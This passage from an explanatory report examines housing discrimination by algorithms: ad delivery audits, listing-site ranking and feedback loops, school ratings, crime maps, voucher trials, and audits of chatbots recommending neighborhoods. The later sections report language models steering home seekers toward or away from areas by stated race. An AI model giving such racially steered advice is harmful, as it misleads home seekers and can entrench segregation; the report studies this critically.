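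Because photos of different people also differ in clothing, lighting and background, the researchers used an image generator to make versions of the same invented person that varied in apparent race, sex and age. The effect remained, and in a statistical model of these ads, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points. The researchers found similar trends in another test that controlled for poverty.

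The job ads showed generated faces on workplace backgrounds and were labeled as employment ads under Meta's special rules. An ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Ads for most of the other jobs showed a gap in the same direction.

These tests date from spring 2022, before Meta began correcting delivery. They are the clearest evidence that a single choice about an ad's picture can change the racial make-up of its audience. A developer who showed only white residents, for whatever reason, could have reached a whiter audience without changing the targeting settings.

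### Google and TikTok

More recent audits have covered platforms other than Meta, but not housing ads. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines Google Search ads that a state agency bought between April and November 2024 to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google delivered the ads disproportionately to users it had labeled male.

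The cause is uncertain because this was a real campaign with no paired ad for comparison. More men may have searched for the terms the agency bid on, or women may have cost more to reach. Google also labels some users' gender as "unknown", and those users may differ from the rest. The agency later reduced the skew by dividing its budget among groups of users. A landlord could not do the same, because Google bars demographic targeting in U.S. housing ads.

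*From Scroll to Sale* (2026) studies how the price of a user's device and the user's behavior relate to the ads TikTok shows them, using two collections totaling more than 24,000 ads. Neither device price nor behavior is a protected trait, and the ads were not specifically for housing.

### Skew and genuine interest

The usual defense of uneven delivery is that people want different things. If country music ads reach mostly white users because those users enjoy country music more, the system is arguably working as intended. Corpus and Koenecke cite research showing that when groups respond at different rates, an uneven audience brings the advertiser more responses for the same money. Requiring a balanced audience would then lower the ad's performance, even if every prediction were accurate.

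The table shows how far each audit separates this explanation from others.

| Audit | What the design rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Housing ads, 2019 (Ali and colleagues) | Targeting, time of day, regional differences | Which feature of the ad caused the gap; real differences in demand for each kind of home |
| Job ads, 2021 (Imana and colleagues) | The same, plus differences in qualifications | Real differences in interest in each employer |
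| Faces, 2022 (Kaplan and colleagues) | The same as for housing, plus clothing and background in the generated images | Real differences in how people respond to each face |
| College ads, 2023–24 (Imana and colleagues) | The same as for housing, plus large differences in selectivity | Familiarity with a college; real differences in interest |
| Google campaign, 2024 (Corpus and Koenecke) | Little, because there was no second ad | Who was searching, competing bids and missing labels |

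Only the transparent-image test described earlier rules out viewers' actual interest as the direct cause, because viewers saw identical white squares. It shows that Facebook acted on its own expectations about an image, but not that those expectations are usually wrong. The hidden pictures also did not advertise housing.

In the image-swap test by Ali and colleagues, men and women clicked at similar rates. Those rates cover only the people Facebook chose to show the ad to, so they don't measure interest among other users. If the system picks the most interested men and the most interested women, the two groups may click equally often even if there are many more interested people of one gender overall.

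For the 2019 housing ads, the audience for cheap homes to buy was whiter than the audience for luxury rentals. Income doesn't obviously explain this, since white households have higher incomes on average, which would suggest the opposite pattern. Higher rates of home ownership among white households could explain part of the difference. What looks like present interest may also reflect past exclusion from housing ads.

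A group's lower predicted interest is also a poor reason to hide an ad from a member who would have responded, because the prediction is an average and many people in that group want the home. Ali and colleagues point out that someone curious about ads aimed at other people can buy a different newspaper or watch another channel. A Facebook user has no comparable way to find the housing ads the system didn't show them.

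Outside auditors also lack the right comparison audience. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's measurements define the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on its services in the past 30 days. Meta gives more weight to people who saw more ads. An auditor knows who was on the uploaded list, but not which of those people have accounts or how often they use them. Audits that use paired ads avoid this problem by comparing one ad with another, so they cannot detect a skew that affects both equally. If Meta showed every housing ad to too few Black users, two housing ads could have identical audiences and pass the test.

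A stronger test of the interest argument would be to show a housing ad to a random sample of the people targeted and record how each group responds. Meta could run this test, but an outside advertiser cannot, because the auction determines who sees the ad.

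## How listing sites rank homes, and whether that changes where people live

Many people look for homes on a listing site such as Zillow, Redfin or Realtor.com, whether or not they have clicked on a housing ad. A search for a three-bedroom house in a large city can return hundreds of homes, and few people look at them all. The order of the results strongly affects each home's exposure, meaning how often and how prominently the site shows it to a person or group. Two people with access to the same listings can therefore see quite different neighborhoods, like the two couples who each saw only the homes their agent had picked.

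### From filters to learned ranking

A listing site first removes every home that doesn't match the user's filters, such as city, top price and minimum number of bedrooms, which the user can see and change at any time. It then orders the remaining homes. It could list the newest or cheapest first, which would show everyone with the same filters the same page. A learned ranking instead uses past behavior to predict which homes each user is most likely to open or save, and puts those at the top.

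In an introduction to its recommendation software, Zillow describes two kinds of models. Collaborative filtering uses only a record of who clicked on what. If many people who opened one house also opened another, the site shows the second house to the next person who opens the first. Content-based models compare features of the homes, such as price and size. They can recommend a new listing that nobody has clicked on yet, which matters when a popular house may sell within days.

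Lin, in *Home Embeddings for Similar Home Recommendations*, describes a Zillow model that combines the two approaches to choose the similar homes shown on each listing's page. The account appears to date from about 2018, so Zillow may have replaced the model since. It works in five steps:

1. The model represents each zip code as an embedding, a list of numbers. It treats the zip codes a user clicks through like the words of a sentence, and gives similar numbers to zip codes that users tend to visit one after another.
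2. It combines those numbers with the home's price, size and other features.
3. It searches the click records for pairs of homes that the same user opened within a few clicks and about 10 minutes of each other, and labels them similar. For each such pair, it also samples five pairs that no user opened together in this way.
4. A neural network learns to give each home a new embedding, of about 25 numbers, that places similar homes close together.
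5. When a user opens a listing, the site looks up the homes nearest to it.

The version that performed best in step 4 learns from three homes at a time. In its usual form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

*Loss = max(0, d(home, co-clicked home) − d(home, other home) + m)*

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin set by the engineers. Suppose m is 0.2, the co-clicked home is 0.3 away and the other home is 0.4 away. The loss is 0.1, so training moves the co-clicked home closer or the other home farther away. Once the other home is at least 0.2 farther away than the co-clicked home, the loss is zero and this set of three homes causes no further adjustment.

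Lin tested the model on Zillow records from Washington State by checking whether it ranked the homes people later clicked on near the top of its recommendations. The score gives more credit for higher positions; in the standard version, a clicked home in position *i* counts for 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so first place is worth 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. Over the first ten positions, the best model scored 21% higher than a baseline that compared features without using click data. The learned embeddings appeared to reflect location most, followed by price and size.

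None of these steps uses a person's race, but the first step learns which areas are related from people's browsing. If Black and white home seekers in a segregated region tend to browse different sets of zip codes, the model will place the zip codes in each set close together. A user who opens one home in a mostly Black area may then see more homes in other mostly Black areas, even if some mostly white areas are just as near and cost the same. This possibility follows from the design, but Lin does not report whether it happened.

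Sites can also build a profile of each user. Zillow's *Beyond Clicks* describes profiles that record the prices, zip codes, home types and bedroom counts a person tends to look at, giving more weight to recent activity. The company updates long-term profiles daily and picks up new views, saves and searches within seconds. It also estimates what the user can afford. The profiles influence search ranking, the homepage and the notifications Zillow sends.

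Engineers at QuintoAndar, a Brazilian housing platform, built embeddings that describe a home's location at several levels of detail (Silva, Nogueira and Bonaldo, 2025, *Location Matters*). They note that renters often consider areas that are not next to each other but have similar prices, public transit or safety. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Guedes and Nogueira, 2026), also from QuintoAndar, uses language models, the technology behind chatbots, to reorder search results.

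### Price, commute and saved searches

Any of these signals can act as a proxy for race, including ones that users choose for good reasons. Price is the most obvious example. White households have higher incomes on average, so a site that ranks homes by what each user can probably afford will tend to show white users different neighborhoods than it shows other users. Few buyers would want a site to ignore their budget. But the 2012 paired tests of agents showed that buyers with similar budgets may still be shown different neighborhoods.

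A commute filter shows only homes within a set travel time of a workplace. If employers in one part of a region have mostly white staff and those in another part have mostly Black staff, the same 30-minute limit will show the two workforces different sets of homes. The filter can also separate groups that differ in car ownership, because a 30-minute bus ride usually reaches fewer suburbs than a 30-minute drive.

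Saved searches prolong the effect of an early choice. Suppose a renter searches the zip code where she already lives, saves the search and lets the site send her new listings. Each alert she opens gives the site more evidence that she likes the area. Zillow gives extra weight to recent activity, so its recommendations could shift if she began to look elsewhere, but alerts for her current zip code give her little reason to do so.

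### School ratings

GreatSchools, a nonprofit, rates schools from 1 to 10, and large real estate sites such as Zillow, Trulia and Redfin have used its ratings. According to *Housing Search Frictions* (Bergman, Chan and Kapor, 2020), the 2015 ratings ranked schools within each state by the share of students who passed state tests. Test scores correlate strongly with the demographics of a school's students, so a buyer who looks only at homes near highly rated schools is also choosing neighborhoods partly by race and income. GreatSchools has since added other measures, including how much students improve from year to year.

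Sean Reardon, a Stanford professor who studies poverty and inequality, said school ratings' link to real estate sites is "partly what makes them dangerous", in an article carried by the university's education policy center (Stanford CEPA, 2020). He thought steering by a good measure of school quality would make sense, but a rating that mainly reflects who attends the school could encourage segregation by income.

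In *Who Captures the Value from Organizational Ratings*, Sharique Hasan and Anuj Kumar tested whether the ratings had this effect. GreatSchools introduced its ratings in different places at different times between 2006 and 2015, so they could see how communities changed as ratings became available. They found that the ratings made communities diverge faster in home values, income, education, and racial and ethnic make-up.

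In an earlier working paper, covered by the education technology magazine THE Journal (2019), the two researchers compared zip codes whose schools were two standard deviations apart in performance. In their most conservative model, home prices in those zip codes diverged by nearly $9,000 after four years of ratings. The researchers also linked the ratings to growth in white and Asian populations.

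Education Week (2019) quoted Kumar as explaining that knowledge is power, "but only for the powerful". Affluent families could afford to move in response to the ratings, while poorer families often could not. Hasan and Kumar also said that segregation existed well before GreatSchools. Their study covers an earlier version of the GreatSchools formula.

Because ratings were introduced at different times in different places, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without them. It still depends on the assumption that places rated early would otherwise have changed in much the same way as places rated later. The study also measures the effect of publishing ratings, not of using them to rank homes.

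### Crime maps

Realtor.com removed the crime map from all its search results in December 2021. The company wanted to avoid penalizing Black and Latino communities, according to The Real Deal's *Realtor.com nixes crime map in effort to promote fair housing* (2021). Its chief executive, David Doctorow, told users the company would "reimagine" how it included safety data, according to Fox Business' *Real estate websites don't include crime data from property listings*.

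Redfin, which was then facing a fair housing lawsuit over its minimum home prices, decided the same month not to add crime data at all. It explained in *Neighborhood Crime Data Doesn't Belong on Real Estate Sites* (2021) that people mean different things by safety, and that some care more about trash on the street than about crime. It also said that police data omit most crimes because most victims never report them, and that the gaps could distort comparisons between neighborhoods.

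Redfin's third reason concerned a federal survey of crime victims, which avoids the problem of unreported crime but may reflect bias in the answers. In 2019, victims described offenders as young, male and Black more often than those groups' shares of the population would suggest. That comparison alone cannot separate biased answers from real differences in who committed the crimes.

In a 2026 letter, Trainor objected that removing crime data leaves buyers less able to make informed decisions. A Realtor.com spokesperson later said the company had begun reviewing reliable crime data sources, according to MortgagePoint's *HUD Urges Real Estate Agents to Share Neighborhood School, Crime Data* (2026).

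An inaccurate crime map can discourage people from visiting neighborhoods that are safer than it suggests. But crime figures can also help buyers notice steering toward areas with more assaults, which the 2012 tests of agents detected. Removing the map doesn't stop a learned ranking from reflecting users' beliefs about crime. If enough users avoid an area they think is dangerous, its homes get fewer clicks and the model may rank them lower.

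### How small differences can grow

Like Meta's ad models, recommendation software learns from behavior that its earlier recommendations helped shape. Lin's model treats two homes as similar only if the same user opened both, and people seldom open homes the site has not shown them. Airbnb, which lists short stays, trains one of its search models on the home a guest booked and the other homes in that guest's search results.

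The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B are the same size and have the same budgets. The city has two areas, North and South, with equally good homes. People in Group A click on 5.5% of the North homes they see and 5.0% of the South homes, perhaps because slightly more of them work in the north. Group B's rates are the reverse. At first, the site splits each group's views equally between the two areas. It then retrains every week and divides the next week's views in proportion to each area's clicks.

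In the first week, 10,000 views by Group A produce 275 clicks on North homes and 250 on South homes. North therefore gets 275/525, or 52.4%, of Group A's views in the second week. It now has more views as well as a higher click rate, so its share of the clicks grows again. The ratio of North views to South views rises by a factor of 5.5/5.0 = 1.1 each time the site retrains:

*North's share after n retrainings = 1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1)*

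This formula assumes that the site can tell the two groups apart perfectly. A more realistic assumption is that the site divides users by browsing history into two profiles, each containing 80% of one group and 20% of the other. In the profile that is mostly Group A, the average click rates are 5.4% for North and 5.1% for South, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.06 each time. The table shows both cases.

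| Retrainings | North's share of views, perfect separation: Group A | Group B | North's share of views, 80% profiles: Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 38.3% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 65.5% | 34.5% |

With perfect separation, a difference of half a percentage point in click rates leads to a 44-point difference in exposure after ten retrainings. With the less accurate profiles, the difference in exposure is still about 17 points. The gap would remain even if both groups came to like the two areas equally after the tenth retraining, because each area would collect clicks in proportion to the views it already had.

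The result depends heavily on the retraining rule. A site that divided clicks by views would recover the true rates of 5.5% and 5.0%. If it then split views in proportion to those rates, North would stay at 52.4% of Group A's views. If it always put the area with the higher rate first, Group A would see North homes at the top of the page after one retraining. Like the auction example, this one cannot be used to estimate the effect on a real site.

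The economist Thomas Schelling described a related process in 1971. In the best-known version of his model, two kinds of households live on the squares of a board. A household moves if the share of its neighbors who are of its own kind falls below some minimum, such as a third. Each move changes the mix of neighbors both where the household leaves and where it arrives, which may prompt other households to move. The board often becomes far more segregated than any household requires.

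In both processes, each step changes the conditions for the next, so a mild difference can grow into a large one. But Schelling's households care who their neighbors are and sort themselves by moving, while in the ranking example the site has changed only what people see, without anyone moving or caring about the neighbors.

If the homes a listing site shows people affect where they move, its rankings and their moves could reinforce each other. A skewed ranking would change who moves where, and those moves would then change the school scores and clicks that the site uses to rank homes. Under the same condition, a ranking could instead work against segregation by showing people mixed neighborhoods where they would be content but had not thought to look.

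### Evidence from randomized trials

Bergman, Chan and Kapor tested whether information on a listing site changes where people live. They worked with GoSection8, since renamed AffordableHousing.com, the largest listing site for families with Housing Choice Vouchers. These federal vouchers pay part of a low-income family's rent. Between May 2015 and February 2017, 5,743 users joined the study, and the site randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Both groups saw the same search results, but when users in the treatment group opened a listing, they also saw a map of local schools with their GreatSchools ratings.

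The economists matched 1,969 of the voucher holders to HUD records to see where they later lived. Families who saw the ratings lived in areas whose assigned schools scored 0.26 points higher on the 10-point scale, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points more students passing state tests. The share of Black or Hispanic students in those schools was 3 percentage points lower. The racial make-up of the neighborhoods did not change significantly.

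The families also accepted less walkable neighborhoods and longer trips downtown, which averaged 2 minutes more than the control group's roughly 15 minutes.

The school ratings did not change how many homes people looked at. Families who saw the ratings sent landlords more inquiries through the site, an average of about 3.1 compared with 2.3 for those who did not, though the difference was only marginally significant. The extra inquiries went mostly to homes near schools rated between 3 and 5. The site had few listings near schools rated 6 or higher, which limited how much better information could help.

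The trial's results do not necessarily contradict Hasan and Kumar's finding that ratings increased segregation, because the two studies measured different things. The trial gave ratings to low-income families who had lacked them on the site, and it had only about three participants in each local market, too few to affect rents or change a neighborhood's make-up. Hasan and Kumar measured what happened to whole communities when everyone could see the ratings and wealthier families could outbid the rest. J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the trial, reports that the site later showed ratings to all its users, but the trial's results cannot be used to predict the effect of that change.

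The study also suggests that people's choices may not reflect their preferences when they lack information. Bergman and colleagues estimated from the choices of families who saw the ratings that a family would accept a commute 54 minutes longer for schools 10 percentile points better. The other families' choices would have produced an estimate of 24 minutes if an analyst had ignored that those families often did not know where the better schools were. A ranking model trained on their clicks could make the same mistake and rank homes as if they cared little about schools.

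*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger intervention, measuring how much personal help changes where voucher families live. The two-part trial involved 712 families with children under 15 in Seattle and the surrounding county. The researchers defined high-opportunity areas as roughly the top third of census tracts, ranked by how well children from low-income families who grew up there did as adults.

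In the first part, from April 2018 to April 2019, half of the families got the standard briefing on how to use a voucher. The other half also got a housing "navigator", who spent about six hours with each family, helped with applications and approached landlords. The program also paid some fees and deposits. The services cost about $2,670 per family. Of the families offered this help, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of the control group. Three years later, 58.6% of the families offered help and 22.4% of the control group lived in such areas.

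The second part separated the elements of the program:

| What families received | Increase in moves to high-opportunity areas, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Information, plus money for those who moved to such an area | 8.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| The same, plus limited help with the search | 13.8 points |
| The full program | 40.8 points |

The full program shows that many families would live elsewhere if the search were easier, so their earlier addresses were a poor guide to where they wanted to live. The first row of the table suggests that information alone has a modest effect, which fits the small changes on GoSection8.

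HUD has been running a larger trial of such services, the Community Choice Demonstration, at several sites. Lubell, Gubits and colleagues (2025) describe its design. According to the Metropolitan Council, the regional government for Minneapolis–Saint Paul, HUD moved the end of enrollment and data collection from April 2028 to June 30, 2026.

Neither the GoSection8 trial nor the Seattle trial changed the order of a site's listings, so neither measures the effect of a commercial ranking. The Seattle navigators also negotiated with landlords, which a ranking does not do. Both trials involved low-income renters who had to find a landlord willing to accept a voucher. A buyer with more money can act more easily on what a site shows, but may also have other sources of information, such as friends or an agent. The trials make it plausible that ranking affects where people move, but they do not show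 how large the effect would be.

### What an outside test of ranking would need

Paired ads cannot test how a listing site ranks homes. The Zillow accounts described above come from the company itself, and neither Lin's article nor *Beyond Clicks* reports results by race or by the racial make-up of neighborhoods. A model would score well on Lin's test by predicting that a user will keep looking in the same kind of area, whether the user preferred that area or had seen little else.

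An auditor could start with pairs of new accounts with the same city and budget. One account in each pair would open homes in mostly white areas, and the other would open homes at similar prices in mostly Black areas. Both would then run the same citywide search, and the auditor would compare the order of the results, giving more weight to homes near the top. Pairs with identical histories would show how much the results vary by chance. If results consistently differed more between accounts with different histories, the site would be redirecting people between neighborhoods based on what they had browsed.

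Such a test would measure how strongly the site responds to a history the auditor invented. To learn whether real Black and white users see different homes, the auditor would also need the site's records, or volunteers willing to share their results pages and state their race. To learn whether the ranking changes where people live, researchers would need to vary the order of the results at random and follow users to their new addresses. That would require a site's cooperation, which Bergman, Chan and Kapor had from GoSection8.

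## Whether chatbots recommend different neighborhoods by race

Researchers have found that the language models behind chatbots can recommend different neighborhoods to home seekers of different races. The size and direction of the difference depend on the model, the city and the request. Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. In the most recent test, three models chose apartments from a fixed list, and changing the renter's name made almost no difference to their choices. No published test appears to cover open-ended neighborhood advice from the leading models of late 2026.

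People usually choose a city or area before they search a listing site, but they can ask a chatbot where to live before choosing one.

### How home seekers use chatbots

Zillow lets people search its listings through an app in OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Realtor.com has launched a search tool that accepts requests in everyday language. Rental companies use chatbots to answer questions, suggest apartments and schedule tours, according to *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026). California has begun to regulate how companies use AI to market apartments.

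Estimates of how many people use these tools vary widely because the surveys asked different groups different questions. Almost 60% of home buyers had used AI in the past year, according to a Bankrate survey covered in KTRH's *Almost 60 Percent of Home Buyers Have Used AI* (2026). The figure was nearly 80% for Gen Z and 35% for baby boomers. A Realtor.com survey found that 82% of Americans use AI for housing market information and that ChatGPT was the most popular choice (REI INK's *82% of Americans Use AI for Housing Market Information, Realtor.com® Survey Finds*).

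Few surveys cover neighborhood advice. Bank of America found that 20% of prospective buyers and current homeowners had used AI for homebuying research. Of those users, 52% had researched neighborhoods, market trends or property values, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *How Are Homebuyers Using AI?* That is about a tenth of everyone surveyed, and some of them may have asked only about prices. According to The Korea Daily's *Home Buyers* (2026), 85% of buyers still rely on a human agent.

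### The 2024 audit of GPT-4

The first large audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It used 168,000 prompts about renting or buying a home in the ten largest U.S. cities where non-Hispanic white residents are less than half of the population. The prompts varied the home seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. In one example, the user writes "I am a white person moving to the Chicago area" and asks which neighborhood to rent in.

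GPT-4 tended to recommend neighborhoods where the user's race was the majority, and the pattern was stronger in more segregated cities. It also directed minority home seekers toward neighborhoods with lower scores on an opportunity index, and often recommended low-scoring areas to people with housing vouchers.

An opportunity index combines several census measures into one number for each area. Samad and colleagues later used the same measures as Liu's team. They converted each measure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and added the scores, reversing the sign of those that suggest disadvantage:

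*Opportunity = z(income) + z(rent) + z(homeownership) − z(poverty) − z(unemployment) − z(public assistance) − z(single motherhood)*

In this later study, zip codes' index scores ranged from −11.6 to 8.55 in Chicago and from −17.4 to 9.97 in Los Angeles. The index is a rough guide to what a neighborhood offers. For example, high rent raises a zip code's score, though a renter on a tight budget would not consider it an advantage.

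Liu and colleagues also found that when a prompt didn't state the user's race, GPT-4's answers resembled those for white users, which they call "default whiteness." An earlier version of the study, with 1,152 prompts, showed the same pattern. In that version, GPT-4 suggested mostly Black, lower-income neighborhoods to a Black woman moving to New York, and wealthier, mostly white areas to white users (People of Color in Tech, 2024).

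Default whiteness has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have treated users as white unless they said otherwise. Or it may have recommended the places that travel guides and relocation articles praise most, which tend to be whiter and richer, and changed its answer only when a user mentioned another race. In either case, a Black user who mentioned race would see different neighborhoods from one who did not.

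### Seven models in four cities

Samad and colleagues then tested seven other models on Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, and added details about what the buyer wanted. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large.

Each prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent with experience in the city and to suggest five zip codes for a homebuyer from out of state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. The prompts came in three versions:

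- The plain prompt gave no other information about the buyer.
- The preference prompt added one of four descriptions of what the buyer wanted.
- The inference prompt added the same description and told the model to work out the buyer's likely priorities before choosing.

The four descriptions were:

- a family with two children and a dog who wanted a single-family home with at least three bedrooms, a garage and a yard;
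- buyers who wanted a single-level house within their preapproved budget and no more than 30 minutes by car from downtown;
- a family with two small children who wanted four bedrooms in a quiet area with good schools and parks, and who valued safety and community;
- buyers who wanted three bedrooms in a lively, walkable area near public transit, shops and nightlife.

The researchers ran every combination 20 times. Each model produced 320 responses to the plain prompt and 1,280 to each of the other two prompts, or 2,880 in total. The seven models together produced 20,160 responses.

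The researchers then calculated each zip code's probability of recommendation, which is its share of all the recommendations a model made to one group of buyers under one condition. For example, if a model gives 20 responses with five zip codes each, it makes 100 recommendations, and a zip code that appears 15 times has a probability of 15%.

To check whether these probabilities followed race, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It ranks the zip codes once by probability of recommendation and once by the share of residents who belong to a given racial group, then compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is:

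*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Here n is the number of zip codes and d is the difference between a zip code's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five zip codes rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by their share of Black residents and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by how often the model recommends them. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

### What the seven models recommended

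The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant correlation between how often they recommended a zip code and the share of its residents who were of the buyer's own race. "Toward" means the model recommended zip codes with a higher share more often, and "away" means it recommended them less often.

| Buyer and city | Plain prompt | Preference prompt | Inference prompt |
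|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Chicago | 1 toward | 2 toward | 2 toward |
| Black, Houston | 1 toward | 2 away | none |
| Black, Los Angeles | 3 toward | 2 toward | 2 toward |
| Black, New York | 1 toward | 2 toward | 1 toward |
| Hispanic, Chicago | 1 toward | 1 toward | none |
| Hispanic, Houston | 1 away | 3 away | 3 away |
| Hispanic, Los Angeles | 2 toward | none | 1 toward |
| Hispanic, New York | 2 toward | 2 away | 1 away |
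| White, Chicago | 2 toward | 1 toward, 1 away | 2 toward |
| White, Houston | 1 toward | 4 toward | 3 toward |
| White, Los Angeles | 2 toward | 2 toward | 3 toward |
| White, New York | 1 toward | 3 toward | 2 toward |

The strongest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral Large with Black buyers in Los Angeles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the most consistent model for Black buyers, accounting for eight of the 17 significant correlations toward Black areas. Most models showed no significant correlation in most conditions.

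Samad and colleagues conclude that adding preferences to the prompt typically increased the number of models that steered. Most of the increase in their table is for white buyers, where the number of significant results rose from 6 to 11. It rose from 6 to 8 for Black buyers, but two of those 8 showed steering away from Black areas, and it stayed at 6 for Hispanic buyers. The preference prompt also produced four times as many responses as the plain one, which can make a weak correlation easier to detect. In New York, for example, a correlation of only 0.27 was significant with the preference prompt.

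The clearest example of steering came from the family in Chicago that wanted good schools, parks, safety and community. The requests were identical except for the family's stated race. When the family was Black, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on the opportunity index. When the family was white, Hispanic or of no stated race, the models recommended mainly North Side zip codes with higher scores.

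Requests about budget and commuting time generally showed no steering except in Houston, possibly because a 30-minute drive from downtown is a definite criterion, while "community" leaves more room for assumptions about who would fit in where. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because the four descriptions differed in many ways.

Houston's results also differed in direction from those of the other cities. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers toward Black areas, with a correlation of 0.55. When the prompt included preferences, no model did this, and Llama 3.1 and Grok 2 directed Black buyers away from Black areas. Several models directed Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas. With the inference prompt, some models directed both groups toward white areas. The researchers suggest that gentrification in Houston may have weakened the link between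 race and neighborhood in the models' training data, but they did not test this.

Asking the model to infer the buyer's priorities first did not reliably reduce steering. For Black buyers, Claude Sonnet 3.7's correlation fell from 0.55 with the preference prompt to 0.45 with the inference prompt in Chicago, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. The results for white buyers were also mixed. For Hispanic buyers in Chicago, the one significant correlation disappeared. In New York, Grok 2 directed Hispanic buyers toward Hispanic areas with the plain prompt but away from them with both the preference and inference prompts, so the reversal began before the model was asked to infer priorities.

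### When a correlation shows steering

A correlation for one group of buyers does not by itself show that the model treated them differently. If a model recommends mostly white areas to everyone, its recommendations to white buyers will correlate with the share of white residents even though the buyers' race had no effect. Paired testing avoids this problem.

The numbers in this example are invented. A city has five zip codes, and every resident is either Black or white. The last three columns show the probability that each zip code is recommended.

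| Zip code | Black residents | No race stated | White buyer | Black buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| E | 80% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

The model gives white buyers the same recommendations as buyers of no stated race, yet for white buyers the correlation with the share of white residents is 1, which looks like extreme steering. It recommends Black areas to Black buyers more often than to anyone else, but for them the correlation with the share of Black residents is −1, which looks like steering away from those areas.

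A better measure is the difference between two sets of recommendations:

*Shift = Σ (probability for Black buyers − probability with no race stated) × share of Black residents*

In the example, the average recommended zip code is 23.5% Black when the prompt gives no race and 29.2% Black when the buyer is Black, a shift of 5.7 percentage points. As in a test of a listing site, comparing the answers to pairs of identical prompts would show how much of the shift could be due to chance.

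The results can also depend on which buyers are compared. Comparing Black buyers with buyers of no stated race shows how mentioning race changes the answer, while comparing them with white buyers is closer to a paired test. If the model's default answers already resemble those for white buyers, the two comparisons will give similar results.

Samad and colleagues ran the no-race prompts needed for such a comparison, and their charts show the correlations for those prompts beside the ones for each race. But they calculated each correlation separately and did not report a statistical test of the differences. Their results for white buyers are therefore weak evidence of steering, because the models may have recommended white areas to everyone. The Chicago maps are better evidence because they compare buyers who made the same request, although they cover only two models and one kind of family.

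### Other limits of the seven-model audit

Many of the individual correlations are also uncertain. Seven models, four cities, three races and three prompts make up to 252 tests, of which about 13 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The table contains 63 significant correlations, far more than 13, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the researchers did not report correcting for multiple tests, so any single result with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be a false alarm.

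Some correlations also appear to rest on very few zip codes. The correlation of 0.90 reported for Mistral Large in Los Angeles has a p-value of 0.002, which implies about ten zip codes or fewer. The calculation probably left out zip codes the model never recommended. If so, it shows which areas the model recommended most often among those it named, but not which parts of the city it never named. Two groups could then receive entirely different lists without either list showing a correlation.

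Zip codes are also large, so the audit could miss steering within them, much as comparing whole census tracts hid part of the gap in the 2012 tests of human agents.

The prompts did not include a dollar budget or an income, so a model could have inferred that a Black buyer had less money and recommended cheaper areas. An agent in a paired test has less room to do this because the testers tell the agent their finances. Such an inference would be a racial stereotype, and acting on it could still be steering. But the audit can't show whether a model made that inference or associated Black buyers with a preference for Black neighborhoods.

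Stating the buyer's race makes the test clear but less realistic. Some people mention their race because they want it taken into account, for example to find a community where they would feel at home. These prompts made no such request and only described the buyer to a model acting as an agent, so the test is closer to the case of an agent who knows a client's race and assumes what the client wants. Mentioning race explicitly can also trigger a model's safeguards, so people who never mention theirs may get different results.

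The researchers turned off web access to test what the models had learned in training. When a home seeker uses ChatGPT with search or a listing app, the answer also depends on which pages or homes the system retrieves and on any instructions and filters companies add. These additions could reduce steering or make it worse.

All four researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, the civil rights group that sued Facebook in 2018, so their employer has an interest in the findings. They reported results that complicate their case, including the reversals in Houston. They also published their prompts so others can repeat the test, which they encourage because developers have since updated the models.

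### How race can enter a conversation unstated

Few people begin a housing search by stating their race, but a chatbot may still receive information about it. The user's name, dialect, earlier conversations, current neighborhood or college can act as a proxy.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four such cues to a user's race: a name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal problems to three models, the most advanced of which was GPT-5.2. They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts.

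GPT-5.2 identified Black users from 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label. For the other cues, the rates were much lower:

| Cue | Prompts from which GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% |

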